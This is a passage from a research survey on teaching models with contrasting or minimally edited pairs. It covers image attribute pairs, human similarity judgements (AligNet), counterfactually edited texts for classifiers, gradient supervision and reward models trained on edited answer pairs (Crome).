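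It is less clear that the pairs had to be hard. The researchers' earlier method changed one attribute at a time by a hand-written rule, producing pairs closer to minimal pairs. It averaged 86.9% for shoes and 84.8% for faces, so nearly all the benefit for faces came from simply using generated pairs. Choosing pairs to confuse the ranking network helped more when the researchers kept all the real pairs and had people label extra generated ones. The new method then gained over 3% on shoes and 8% on faces, almost double the earlier method's gain.

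The images in an adversarial pair also differ in more than the intended concept. For example, when the system learned to vary how masculine a face looked, it also changed the smile. A person can still judge such a pair correctly, but the comparison is ambiguous in the same way as a feature trace that leads away from a laptop and a cup at once.

The researchers also tried the second step without people. They kept all the real labels and added an equal number of generated pairs, labelled according to the settings that had produced them. Average accuracy on shoes rose to 89.1%, higher than with human labels for half the pairs, and on faces it was 84.6%. This method still needed scored images, because the image generator had first learned from 38,000 shoe images and 11,000 face images with scores for every attribute.

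### The difference people notice first

Two shoes can differ in dozens of ways, but someone comparing them mentions only a few. Chen and Grauman (2018), in *Compare and Contrast*, tried to predict which difference comes to mind first. For each of 4,990 pairs of shoes and 1,463 pairs of faces, seven people chose the most noticeable difference from a list of ten properties.

At least three of the seven judges chose the same property for 77% of the shoe pairs and 87% of the face pairs. If everyone had picked at random, this would have happened about 25% of the time. People therefore agree somewhat on what stands out, but the judges still named an average of 3.8 different properties for each pair of shoes.

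Chen and Grauman's program predicts which properties people will notice when they compare two images. For each property, it receives the average of the two images' scores and the gap between them, for a total of 20 numbers per pair. A simple classifier for each property then estimates how likely people are to mention it. This lets the program learn, for instance, that a gap in one property matters less when both images already have a lot of it. Its predictions were more accurate than those of the best alternative by about 20 to 22 percentage points for shoes and 6 to 15 for faces. The alternatives included simply choosing the property with the widest gap and using a model that processed each image separately.

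People found descriptions based on these predictions more natural. Judges compared a description of three predicted differences with a description of three true differences chosen at random. They preferred the description of predicted differences 69% of the time for shoes and 61% for faces.

The predictions can also help a program interpret what a teacher says. If a customer rejects a shoe and asks for something "more formal", formality is probably the most noticeable difference between that shoe and the one the customer has in mind. A slightly more formal shoe in a completely different colour would satisfy the request, but a customer who wanted that shoe would probably have mentioned the colour. Chen and Grauman used this reasoning to order search results that satisfied the same number of requests, and the wanted shoe moved up the list in the first few rounds. However, they tested the method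 on simulated users, who were assumed to name the most noticeable difference 75% of the time. The test shows how much the method helps if people behave that way, but doesn't establish that they do.

### Which image is the odd one out?

All these methods need a name for the property. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two, without giving a reason. *SIRL* uses essentially the same task with a robot's movements, but psychologists have collected far more responses to images. The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about 1,854 images, each showing a different object.

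A vision network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a simple product of two lists, $S_{ij}$, measures how similar the network finds images $i$ and $j$. The usual model of a choice among three images is

$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ are most alike}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

Suppose the similarity is 2 between a lizard and a dog, 1 between the lizard and a fern, and 0 between the dog and the fern. The model then picks the fern as the odd one out with 67% probability, the dog with 24% and the lizard with 9%.

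Networks differ widely in how well they predict people's choices. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), networks trained on images with accompanying text, or on very large image collections, generally matched people's choices best. Networks trained only on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, made many mistakes even on triplets that people answered very consistently.

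In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used the THINGS choices to change the networks themselves. They started with SigLIP, a strong network trained on images and text, and learned an adjustment $x' = Wx + b$ to its output so that the adjusted similarities predicted people's choices. A penalty kept $W$ close to a simple rescaling, so that images that were already close neighbours mostly stayed close. For each triplet, the training target was an estimate of how people's answers would be divided, rather than a single right answer. Agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%. Guessing gives 33%, and people's own inconsistency limits any model to about 67%.

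The THINGS images are too few to retrain a large network, so the researchers used the adjusted SigLIP to train other networks. They ran it on ten million triplets of ImageNet photographs and trained seven other networks to reproduce its probabilities, with a penalty for large changes to their original parameters. They call the method AligNet. To test it, they collected new choices from 473 people about three kinds of triplets.

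| The three images | Networks' agreement with the majority before training | After training | One person's agreement with the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three broadly different categories | 35–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from the same category | 41–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |

A network can beat the human figure because it predicts the majority's answer, while any one person has quirks.

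On the triplets in the last row, the largest network trained only on labelled photographs already agreed with the majority 94% of the time, so it had little room to improve. But on triplets from three different categories, it agreed only 35% of the time, close to guessing. It had learned from category labels which pictures belong together, but very little about how the categories relate. A medium-sized network of the same type placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their similar texture, colour or background. After training with AligNet, it placed lizards near other animals.

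Some of this improvement came from copying a stronger network, not from human judgements. When the medium-sized network learned from the unadjusted SigLIP, its score on the first kind of triplet rose from 36% to 56%. Learning from the adjusted SigLIP raised it to 68%. For DINOv2, a network trained without labels or text, copying alone lowered the score from 57% to 49%, while AligNet raised it to 69%. The researchers later tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading general-purpose model of 2025, on the same triplets. It scored 61% on the first two kinds and 90% on the third, so broad training on images and language had closed much of the gap without any similarity judgements.

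AligNet also made the networks more useful for other tasks. In the hardest test, a classifier had to learn each new category from a single labelled picture. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate on breeds of cats and dogs. The networks also got better at recognising members of a category that differed from the examples they had learned from, such as poodles after learning "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers. Weaker networks generally gained more than stronger ones. On photographs chosen because they mislead computer vision, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average. These results compare each network before and after the whole procedure, so on their own they don't separate the effect of people's judgements from that of the stronger teacher.

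However, eight of the 40 one-picture tests showed no improvement, and SigLIP networks became slightly worse at recognising blurred or noisy photographs and artistic versions of objects, such as sketches and sculptures. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that their method does not account for context or for differences between individuals and cultures. For example, someone sorting groceries and someone studying zoology might pick different odd ones out from the same three pictures.

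### Correcting a wrong search result

Similarity judgements are good for placing broad categories, but image search engines often get one small detail wrong. Someone who searches for a person playing chess alone may get a picture with the right board and outdoor setting but several players. *RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this error into a training example by editing the picture so that only one player remains. The original picture is what Winston called a near miss, and the edited one is its corrected version. The two are nearly the same except for the detail the system got wrong, so that detail is what the system is taught.

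RePair trains CLIP, a search system that converts images and captions into lists of numbers and matches those that are most similar. It collects CLIP's highest-ranked wrong results, both pictures wrongly matched to a caption and captions wrongly matched to a picture. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks that each result is wrong and writes an instruction for the smallest correction. Gemini edits the captions, and an image model edits the pictures. RePair makes three versions and keeps the one most similar to the original. CLIP then learns to match the corrected item and reject the original, with both in the same small group of training examples. These pairs can also be used for gradient supervision, which trains a network on the direction of the change between the original and corrected items.

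The table shows how often the right item came first, on two standard collections of captioned photographs.

| Search | CLIP with ordinary training | With RePair |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, finding a caption for a picture | 87.9% | 90.1% |
| Flickr30K, finding a picture for a caption | 74.6% | 76.4% |
| COCO30K, finding a caption for a picture | 60.5% | 62.6% |
| COCO30K, finding a picture for a caption | 44.2% | 46.1% |

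In all four tests, RePair beat ten other ways of adding artificial or altered examples. It used 107,000 new items, while the others used 145,000 to 435,000. The improvements were modest and shrank when Liu and colleagues used a larger version of CLIP or about four times as many training photographs, probably because fewer near misses were left to correct.

Further tests on COCO30K show that the method needs both CLIP's own mistakes and corrected versions of them. When the researchers edited randomly chosen items instead of CLIP's mistakes, the results were no better than with ordinary training. When they used the mistakes as examples to reject but left out the corrected versions, accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points for captions and hardly at all for pictures.

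On a separate test of whether CLIP connects properties with the right objects, RePair raised accuracy from 62.6% to 64.8%, the highest of the methods compared. It helped less with relations, such as who is doing what to whom, where two methods that only varied the images scored higher.

People wrote the original captions, but no one labelled or approved the new pairs before training. Gemini determined what counted as an error and how to correct it. Liu and colleagues checked 800 of the finished pairs by hand and judged over 92% to be valid contrasts. The captions were more reliable than the pictures, because an image model that removes the extra chess players may also change parts of the scene that had nothing to do with the mistake.

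## Do counterfactual edits of texts make classifiers learn the intended concept?

It is hard to edit a picture without disturbing something else in the scene, but changing a few words of a text can reverse its meaning and leave the rest exactly as it was. Several research groups have used such edits to show a classifier, a program that assigns labels to texts, which words a label depends on.

### Film reviews with the opposite verdict

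In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected edits for two tasks. One was deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The other was natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it or does neither.

Workers on Mechanical Turk received a review with its label and rewrote it so that the opposite label applied. The result had to make sense, and they were not to change anything unnecessarily. An invented pair shows the idea:

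- **Negative:** A horror film set on a submarine. The plot is a mess, and I checked my watch twice.
- **Positive:** A horror film set on a submarine. The plot is a marvel, and I never checked my watch.

Each edit took about five minutes and earned the worker $0.65. Two workers edited each review, and the words they changed overlapped by 26% on average, with less overlap in long reviews than in short ones. In the inference task, workers rewrote one sentence of a pair and kept the other. They did this for each sentence and for each of the two other labels, so every original pair came with four edits.

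The researchers trained several classifiers on 1,707 original reviews, on one edited version of each, and on both together. The table shows the percentage of new reviews the classifiers labelled correctly. The word-weighting classifier is a support vector machine, which gives each word a fixed weight. BERT is a neural network already trained on a large amount of text.

| Training reviews | Word weights, original reviews | Word weights, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
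|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and the edits | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

After training on original reviews alone, the word-weighting classifier did no better than guessing on edited ones. After training on edited reviews alone, it did nearly as badly on originals. Only training on a mixture of the two worked for both. Compared with training on the same number of ordinary reviews, the mixture lowered accuracy on original reviews by less than two percentage points. It raised accuracy on edited reviews by 33 points for the word-weighting classifier and 9 points for BERT.

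The edited test reviews came from the same workers as the edited training reviews, which favours the mixture, so text from other sources is a fairer test. On Amazon product reviews, BERT was right 85.1% of the time after training on the mixture and 80.0% after training on the same number of ordinary film reviews. The mixture also gave better results on Twitter messages (82.9% against 79.3%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% against 85.3%). Across five kinds of classifier and these three sources, training on the mixture gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons.

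### The same edits as a test

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed using edits to test programs instead of training them. Experts, often the dataset's creators, made small changes to examples from its test set, usually so that the correct answer changed. An original and its variants form a contrast set, and a program passes only if it gets all of them right.

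One of the ten contrast-set collections tests grammar. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last phrase belongs with "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", it belongs with "spaghetti". A parser that scored 95.7% on a standard test got both versions right in only 17.3% of 150 such pairs. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the variants, while people scored about 94% on both. Contrast sets can expose a program's shortcuts but can't prove that it has learned the concept, because the experts cannot try every possible change.

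Those programs date from 2020 or earlier. In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT trained on more text. Without training on edited texts, it correctly classified 94.1% of original film reviews and 92.3% of edited ones, so the gap had nearly closed. But its accuracy at detecting sexism fell from 92.7% to 49.2% when workers had rewritten sexist messages to make them harmless.

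### Why edits should help

Suppose 100 training reviews contain the word "horror", and 70 of them are negative. A classifier can gain accuracy by treating the word as a sign of a negative review. An editor then reverses the verdict of each review but keeps the word, because it describes the genre and not the reviewer's opinion. The edits add 70 positive reviews and 30 negative ones, so "horror" now appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews and no longer helps predict the label. A classifier trained only on the edits learns that "horror" is a sign of a positive review, which helps explain why training on edits alone fails.

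Editors only need to know what makes a review positive; they don't have to notice beforehand that "horror" is a spurious feature. In the film experiment, word-weighting classifiers trained on originals alone gave large weights to "romantic", "will", "script" and "horror". Training on both originals and edits broke these associations.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, put this argument in causal terms. Their model is linear and has one hidden cause. For example, let $z$ be a film's budget, $x_1$ how favourably the review describes the film, and $x_2$ how little it sounds like a review of a horror film. Suppose that horror films tend to be cheap and cheap films tend to be bad. With every coefficient set to 1,

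$$x_1 = z + u_1, \qquad x_2 = z + u_2, \qquad y = x_1 + u_y,$$

where $y$ is the overall verdict and each $u$ is independent random variation. Let $z$ and all the $u$ terms have a variance of 1.

If a program measures $x_1$ exactly, the best linear prediction of $y$ has a weight of 1 on $x_1$ and 0 on $x_2$, because genre adds nothing to an exact measure of how favourable the description is. But if the program measures $x_1$ with a random error that also has a variance of 1, the best weights become 0.6 and 0.2, so the program uses genre to compensate for the error. As the error grows, the weights approach 0 and 0.5. A computer reads words without error, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data captures their meaning imperfectly, which has a similar effect.

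An editor sets $x_1$ directly, so it no longer depends on the budget. Genre is then unrelated to the verdict, and its weight falls to zero even if the program still misreads $x_1$. The researchers also considered the reverse case, where the reviewer's verdict determines the wording. In that case, a program relies on genre even when it reads the wording perfectly, and editing again breaks the link.

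Under the model, random noise in the words that determine the label should make a classifier rely more on spurious features, while noise in the other words should make it rely on them less. Kaushik and colleagues tested this using passages that people had identified as deciding the label. When they replaced those passages with random words, a word-weighting classifier lost about 11 points on film reviews and 29 on Yelp reviews. When they replaced the rest of the text instead, it lost about 10 points on film reviews but gained 1.5 on Yelp reviews.

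In the inference task, adding noise outside the important passages lowered accuracy on every dataset, but by less on new datasets (2.3 to 5.5 points) than on the original one (6.2 points). Choosing the passages by the network's attention weights did not produce the same pattern, which suggests that people contributed something the network lacked. Kaushik and colleagues call the analysis speculative, since real texts aren't neatly divided into $x_1$ and $x_2$.

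### When ordinary examples do as well

An edit takes about as long as writing a new inference example, so a teacher with a fixed budget has to choose between them, and on inference the edits look less attractive. In the 2019 experiment, BERT scored 77.8% on the ordinary test after training on 8,300 ordinary examples, and 73.5% after training on the same number of mixed ordinary and edited examples. On edited examples, it scored 67.1% with the mixture, compared with 55.4% with the 8,300 ordinary examples and 64.3% with 500,000 ordinary examples.

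Which result matters more depends on whether the skill carries over to new material. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared the same two kinds of training set by training a smaller version of RoBERTa and testing it on MultiNLI, an inference dataset with sentences from ten different sources. The mixture did no better than the ordinary examples. It beat training on the 1,700 originals alone, so adding edits helped, but they were not a substitute for new examples.

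Huang and colleagues point to a lack of variety. Each original appeared alongside four near-copies, so the mixture contained only 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary examples.

Training on the mixture also made the classifier less robust in one respect. The researchers added "and false is not true" to the end of the test hypotheses, which doesn't change the correct answer, and the classifier did worse than it had after training on either the ordinary examples or the 1,700 originals. Words such as "not" were already associated with contradiction in the originals, and the editors may have strengthened the association by inserting "not" whenever they needed a contradiction.

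### What editors leave alone

A more basic difficulty is that editing cannot distinguish a spurious feature from a relevant one that the editors happened not to change. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating pizza. An editor can contradict "the two children are eating" by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, as "horror" did, and the classifier learns to ignore the number.

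Joshi and He analysed this in a small linear model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature equals $y$ times its mean, plus random noise with a variance of 1. Suppose the means are 0.5 for the verb, 0.87 for the number and 1 for a spurious cue, which makes the cue the most predictive single feature during training. An edit moves a feature to its typical value for the opposite label. With unlimited examples, a least-squares classifier learns the weights below, and its accuracy depends on how the cue behaves after training.

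| Training data | Weights (verb, number, cue) | Cue works as in training | Cue becomes random | Cue reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.17, 0.29, 0.33 | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Edits to verb and number | 0.25, 0.43, 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Edits to the verb only | 0.40, 0, 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Complete edits give the best classifier that ignores the cue. A classifier trained on edits to the verb only also ignores the cue, but it loses the more informative of the two relevant features, so it does worse than a classifier trained without edits unless the cue becomes actively misleading.

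How much partial editing hurts depends on how informative the edited features are. Let $a$ be the squared mean of the edited feature, on a scale where the squared means of all the relevant features add up to 1. Once the cue is random, the average squared difference between the classifier's score and that of the ideal classifier is

$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)},$$

compared with 1/6 for training without edits. Partial edits are therefore worse whenever $a$ is below 0.5. (Joshi and He's proof puts the threshold at about 0.77, but it leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited features.) In the example, $a$ is 0.25 and the errors are 0.30 and 0.17.

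Their experiments show the same effect in a milder form. They sorted the inference edits by type, such as inserting words, replacing single words or changing a negation. RoBERTa scored 79.3% on new insertions after training on 700 originals and 700 insertions, compared with 74.9% after training on 1,400 ordinary examples. But training with insertions led to lower scores than training on ordinary examples for edited negations (55.0% against 69.3%) and replaced words (67.8% against 75.2%).

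This did not happen with every type of edit. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on edits that replaced words also helped with all four other types of edit tested. Those training sets had 9,427 examples and only 683 edits, so the classifier still saw plenty of ordinary, varied examples. Joshi and He also found that most of the harm disappeared with a larger inference set in which 10% of the examples were edits.

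Adding more types of edit without adding more examples improved accuracy on MultiNLI. But collecting more edits eventually stopped helping, and beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary data did better. Edits made almost no difference to BERT (60.2% against 59.7%) but lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0%, perhaps because RoBERTa could already learn more of the relevant features from ordinary examples.

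### Training on the difference

In all these experiments, the researchers shuffled originals and edits together without telling the classifier which texts formed a pair. Winston's arch program instead learned from a near miss by comparing it with a stored description. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel argue in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) that shuffling discards useful information.

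Suppose a classifier represents each review by two numbers, one for opinion and one for genre. An original at (−1, 1) is negative, and its edit at (1, 1) is positive. A score of 0.8 × opinion + 0.6 × genre gives −0.2 for the original and 1.4 for the edit. Both predicted labels are correct, although the classifier gives genre nearly as much weight as opinion. But the pair shows that a change of (2, 0), which leaves genre the same, is enough to change the label.

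Gradient supervision trains the network to respond to that direction. The gradient $g$ is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. If $x_i$ is the original and $x_j$ the edit, the extra loss is

$$L = 1 - \frac{g \cdot (x_j - x_i)}{\|g\|\,\|x_j - x_i\|}.$$

The loss is zero when the two directions match. In the example the gradient is (0.8, 0.6), so the loss is 0.2, and training can only reduce it by lowering the weight on genre relative to opinion. A real network works with long lists of numbers that represent a text or an image. Training combines this loss with the ordinary one for predicting the labels correctly.

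For film reviews, the researchers used a simpler network than BERT. Adding the edits as ordinary examples raised its accuracy on edited reviews from 55.3% to 88.7%, and gradient supervision raised it to 91.2%. Accuracy also rose slightly on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp. When the researchers matched reviews at random instead of using the true pairs, accuracy on film reviews fell to about the level of guessing, so the correct pairing mattered.

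The inference results are less convincing. Accuracy on MultiNLI was 46.0% without edits and fell to 42.4% when edits were added as ordinary examples. Gradient supervision raised it to 46.8%, only 0.8 points above using no edits. Randomly matched pairs reached 45.7%, so most of the recovery from 42.4% depended little on which texts were paired.

Teney and colleagues also tried the method on photographs. The network had to list the objects in each photograph, and the edited versions had one kind of object erased, such as the person on a surfboard. The scores are mean average precision, which is higher when the network ranks correct labels above incorrect ones.

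| Training | Original photographs | Edited photographs | Edited photographs with new combinations of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 71.8 | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| Originals and edits | 72.1 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| With gradient supervision | 72.9 | 65.2 | 57.7 |
| With gradient supervision on random pairs | 71.8 | 63.9 | 56.1 |

Here the pairing helped a little everywhere, but most of the improvement on edited photographs came from adding such photographs to the training data. In a third experiment, the network answered questions about pictures, and the edits hid the parts that people had looked at to find the answer. Gradient supervision raised overall accuracy from 46.0% to 46.8%. The whole gain came from yes-or-no questions, and the researchers warn that results on these vary a great deal by chance.

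They used simple networks and small datasets throughout. *SALAD* uses pairs in a newer way, with RoBERTa-large. For each original text, Bae and colleagues made a copy with some unimportant words hidden and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write an edit with the opposite label. They trained the network to make the original's representation close to the copy's and far from the edit's, with a loss much like the one *SIRL* uses for robot movements.

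The new method averaged 93.1% accuracy over six sets of reviews and messages, compared with 90.7% for human edits used as ordinary examples and 88.2% for no added data. It changed both the edits and the training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the pairing contributed. Randomly swapping, inserting and deleting words without changing the label, which takes almost no work, reached 91.5%.

Edits mattered more for detecting sexism. On rewritten messages, the network trained with human edits was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 88.5% for *SALAD* and 37.7% for random word changes. But on messages from another source, all three scored between 81.6% and 83.4%, and the network without added data scored 81.0%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came on the kind of rewriting the network had seen in training.

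### Edits written by language models

Language models can write edits far more cheaply than people, and with more variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) allowed larger edits than the minimal ones Kaushik and colleagues had required. In some settings, training on these looser edits produced better sentiment classifiers than training on human edits, which fits Joshi and He's argument that variety matters. But a larger edit is also more likely to change something irrelevant, which makes it less clear from the pair what the label depends on.

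In *CREST* (2023), adding machine-written edits equal to 4% of a large set of film reviews improved accuracy on every dataset tested, but when the edits equaled 85% of the set, accuracy on other kinds of text began to fall.

An edit that fails to change the label does more direct harm. If half of the edits still express the original opinion but carry the opposite label, a quarter of the combined training set is mislabeled. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, asked 90 people to label edits by five models from the Qwen and Llama families. Between 42% and 73% of the film-review edits had changed the verdict, depending on the model and the prompting method. For news articles, 62% to 87% of the edits had changed the topic, and all the inference edits in the sample succeeded.

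Other language models were poor at finding the failures. Even the best judge's estimates of the success rates differed from people's by an average of 23 percentage points. Models trained on a dataset were the best at labelling its ordinary texts but often among the worst at checking edits. The most reliable judges had no special training on the dataset and came from a different family than the model that wrote the edits. Classifiers did better when the judge's labels agreed more closely with people's. Wang and colleagues conclude that full automation is probably not good enough yet.

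One remedy is to have people label the edits instead of writing them. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) describes a system in which people teach a program their own categories this way. The edits helped most when the program started with few or no labelled real examples.

Another approach, used in *iFlip* (2026), is to give a language model feedback on each failed edit and have it revise the edit. This nearly doubled the success rate compared with asking once, but took much more computing time.

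Better edits don't guarantee a better classifier, and recent studies have measured only modest benefits. In *Macro* (2026), adding edits from a plainly prompted model lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2% on two multilingual datasets. Only edits from a model specially trained to write them helped on both. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), machine-written edits made inference classifiers less robust in English but more robust in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, for which language models usually have less training text.

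Most of this research concerns classifiers that choose from a short list of labels. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that few studies have used edits to fine-tune large language models, and extends the approach to question answering.

### Editing the input instead of the training data

Users of a large language model usually cannot retrain it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, proposed making the edits when the model is already in use. Their edits do the opposite of Kaushik's, changing the spurious feature and keeping everything that determines the label.

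Suppose a student submits a solution to a maths problem and adds, "I think this solution is correct." The model should grade the solution without being swayed by the remark. The method produces one version of the text for each possible value $s$ of the shortcut, which here means a student who thinks the solution is correct, thinks it is incorrect or is unsure. It then averages the model's answers:

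$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s\, M(x_s),$$

where $M(x_s)$ is the model's probability that the solution is correct when the text contains remark $s$, and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, equal weights give 0.6 whichever remark the student actually wrote.

Matton and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, using any fixed weights ranks solutions in the same order as the best possible grader that ignores the remark, but the resulting probabilities can still be too high or too low. To correct this, a second version weights each text by its probability under the language model. This works only if the model's text probabilities match the data it learned to classify from, so the full method, Select-CTTA, runs three checks on unlabelled texts and uses equal weights if any check fails.

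They tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on this grading task and on telling attorneys from paralegals in short biographies. The shortcut in the biographies was gender. In the training data, one value of the shortcut appeared in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. They swapped these percentages in the test data. The table shows how often a model scored a randomly chosen correct solution above an incorrect one, or ranked an attorney and a paralegal in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5.

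| Task and training | Model alone | With Select-CTTA | Model trained without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, trained on texts and labels | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Maths, trained on labels only | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Maths, no extra training | 0.11 | 0.61 | – |
| Occupations, trained on texts and labels | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Occupations, trained on labels only | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Occupations, no extra training | 0.76 | 0.79 | – |

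The 0.11 is striking because nobody had trained those models to follow the student's remark. They already followed it so often that they usually ranked the solutions in the wrong order.

Averaging needs no labelled examples, but somebody has to know what the shortcut is and list its possible values. Kaushik's editors, by contrast, could remove the influence of "horror" without suspecting it. A simple rule was enough to swap the remark about the solution, but changing the gender in a biography took another language model, Claude Opus. Even when the student's opinion no longer counts, a model still has to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. Models without extra training scored 0.61 on this, only slightly better than guessing.

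## How are paired answers used to teach a language model what makes an answer good?

"A good answer" is a looser concept than "a positive review", and developers usually teach it by ranking. A person or a language model reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns from many such choices to score any answer. Training minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ for each pair, where $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly, or have it write several and keep the best-scoring one. Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

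### Why an ordinary pair is a poor contrast

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. One answer gives the right time in a friendly paragraph with a tip about cold water. The other gives the wrong time in one curt sentence. A preference for the first could be due to its accuracy, length or tone.

If the score is a weighted sum of properties that matter, $C_i$, and properties that don't, $S_j$, the difference between two answers is

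$$\Delta = \sum_i a_i\,\Delta C_i + \sum_j b_j\,\Delta S_j.$$

If two answers differ only in accuracy, every $\Delta S_j$ is zero and the label is evidence about accuracy alone.

Ordinary pairs are often far from this ideal. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a public collection in which the two answers are just replies to the same Reddit post.

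### Editing one quality at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, have a language model write better-controlled pairs. Their method, Crome, starts with about 60,000 ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads each question with its two answers and names five attributes that should matter for that question. For each attribute, it lists what in an answer would strengthen or weaken that attribute.

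Gemini then makes the preferred answer worse in one attribute at a time, and the rejected answer better in one attribute at a time, while trying to leave everything else alone. This produces ten new pairs for each original pair. Crome also adds ties, which it makes by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. The egg question could lead to these pairs:

| Question | First answer | Second answer | Label |
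|---|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg for a runny yolk? | Six minutes, then put it in cold water to stop it cooking. | Twelve minutes, then put it in cold water to stop it cooking. | First is better (accuracy) |
| The same | Eggs are so versatile! Boil yours for six minutes. | Eggs are so versatile! Boil yours for ten minutes. | First is better (accuracy) |
| The same | Six minutes, then put it in cold water to stop it cooking. | Six minutes. | First is better (completeness) |
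| Why do cats purr? | Six minutes, then put it in cold water to stop it cooking. | Six minutes. | Tie |

The third pair can also teach a reward model to favor length, because the more complete answer is longer. The last pair uses the same two answers but makes both useless, so a reward model that scores the longer one higher makes an error. Nobody has to know beforehand that length is a spurious feature.

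The full loss is

$$L = -\sum_{\text{ranked}} \log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the experiments. (The paper prints the second term with the opposite sign, which would reward unequal scores.) Apart from the factor of a half, the loss for ties is the one that FERL uses for the starts and ends of feature traces.

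Before the final training, Crome filters the new pairs with an ordinary reward model, which estimates the probability that one answer is better than the other. Crome keeps a pair only if this estimate is more than 0.2 away from the target, which is 1 for the better answer in a ranked pair and 0.5 for a tie. If the model already gives six minutes a 95% probability of being a better answer than twelve, Crome drops the pair. If it gives the longer answer about cats a 75% probability of being better, Crome keeps the tie. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

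However, the ties compare only off-topic answers, so a network could satisfy all of them and still favour longer answers when the answers are relevant. Srivastava and colleagues similarly say that the ties teach the model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. They also tried a second kind of tie, in which a language model rewrites the worse answer in its original style to match the substance of the better one. This covers relevant answers, but the rewritten substance didn't always match.

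They also proved, for a simplified model, that the error in the learned weights grows very slowly with the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that editing a quality never changes a spurious feature. The third pair above violates that assumption, and the paper cites such side effects as one reason for adding ties.

### How well Crome works

The main test was RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The researchers compared Crome against training on the original pairs alone and against RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other questions. The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly by versions of Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. Each version reads both answers together and chooses one.

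| Test | Original pairs | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| – Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| – Hard chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| – Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| – Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

Crome had the highest RewardBench average with all three base models tested, both in this format and when each answer received its own score. Most of the improvement was in safety and reasoning. In hard chat, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six comparisons.

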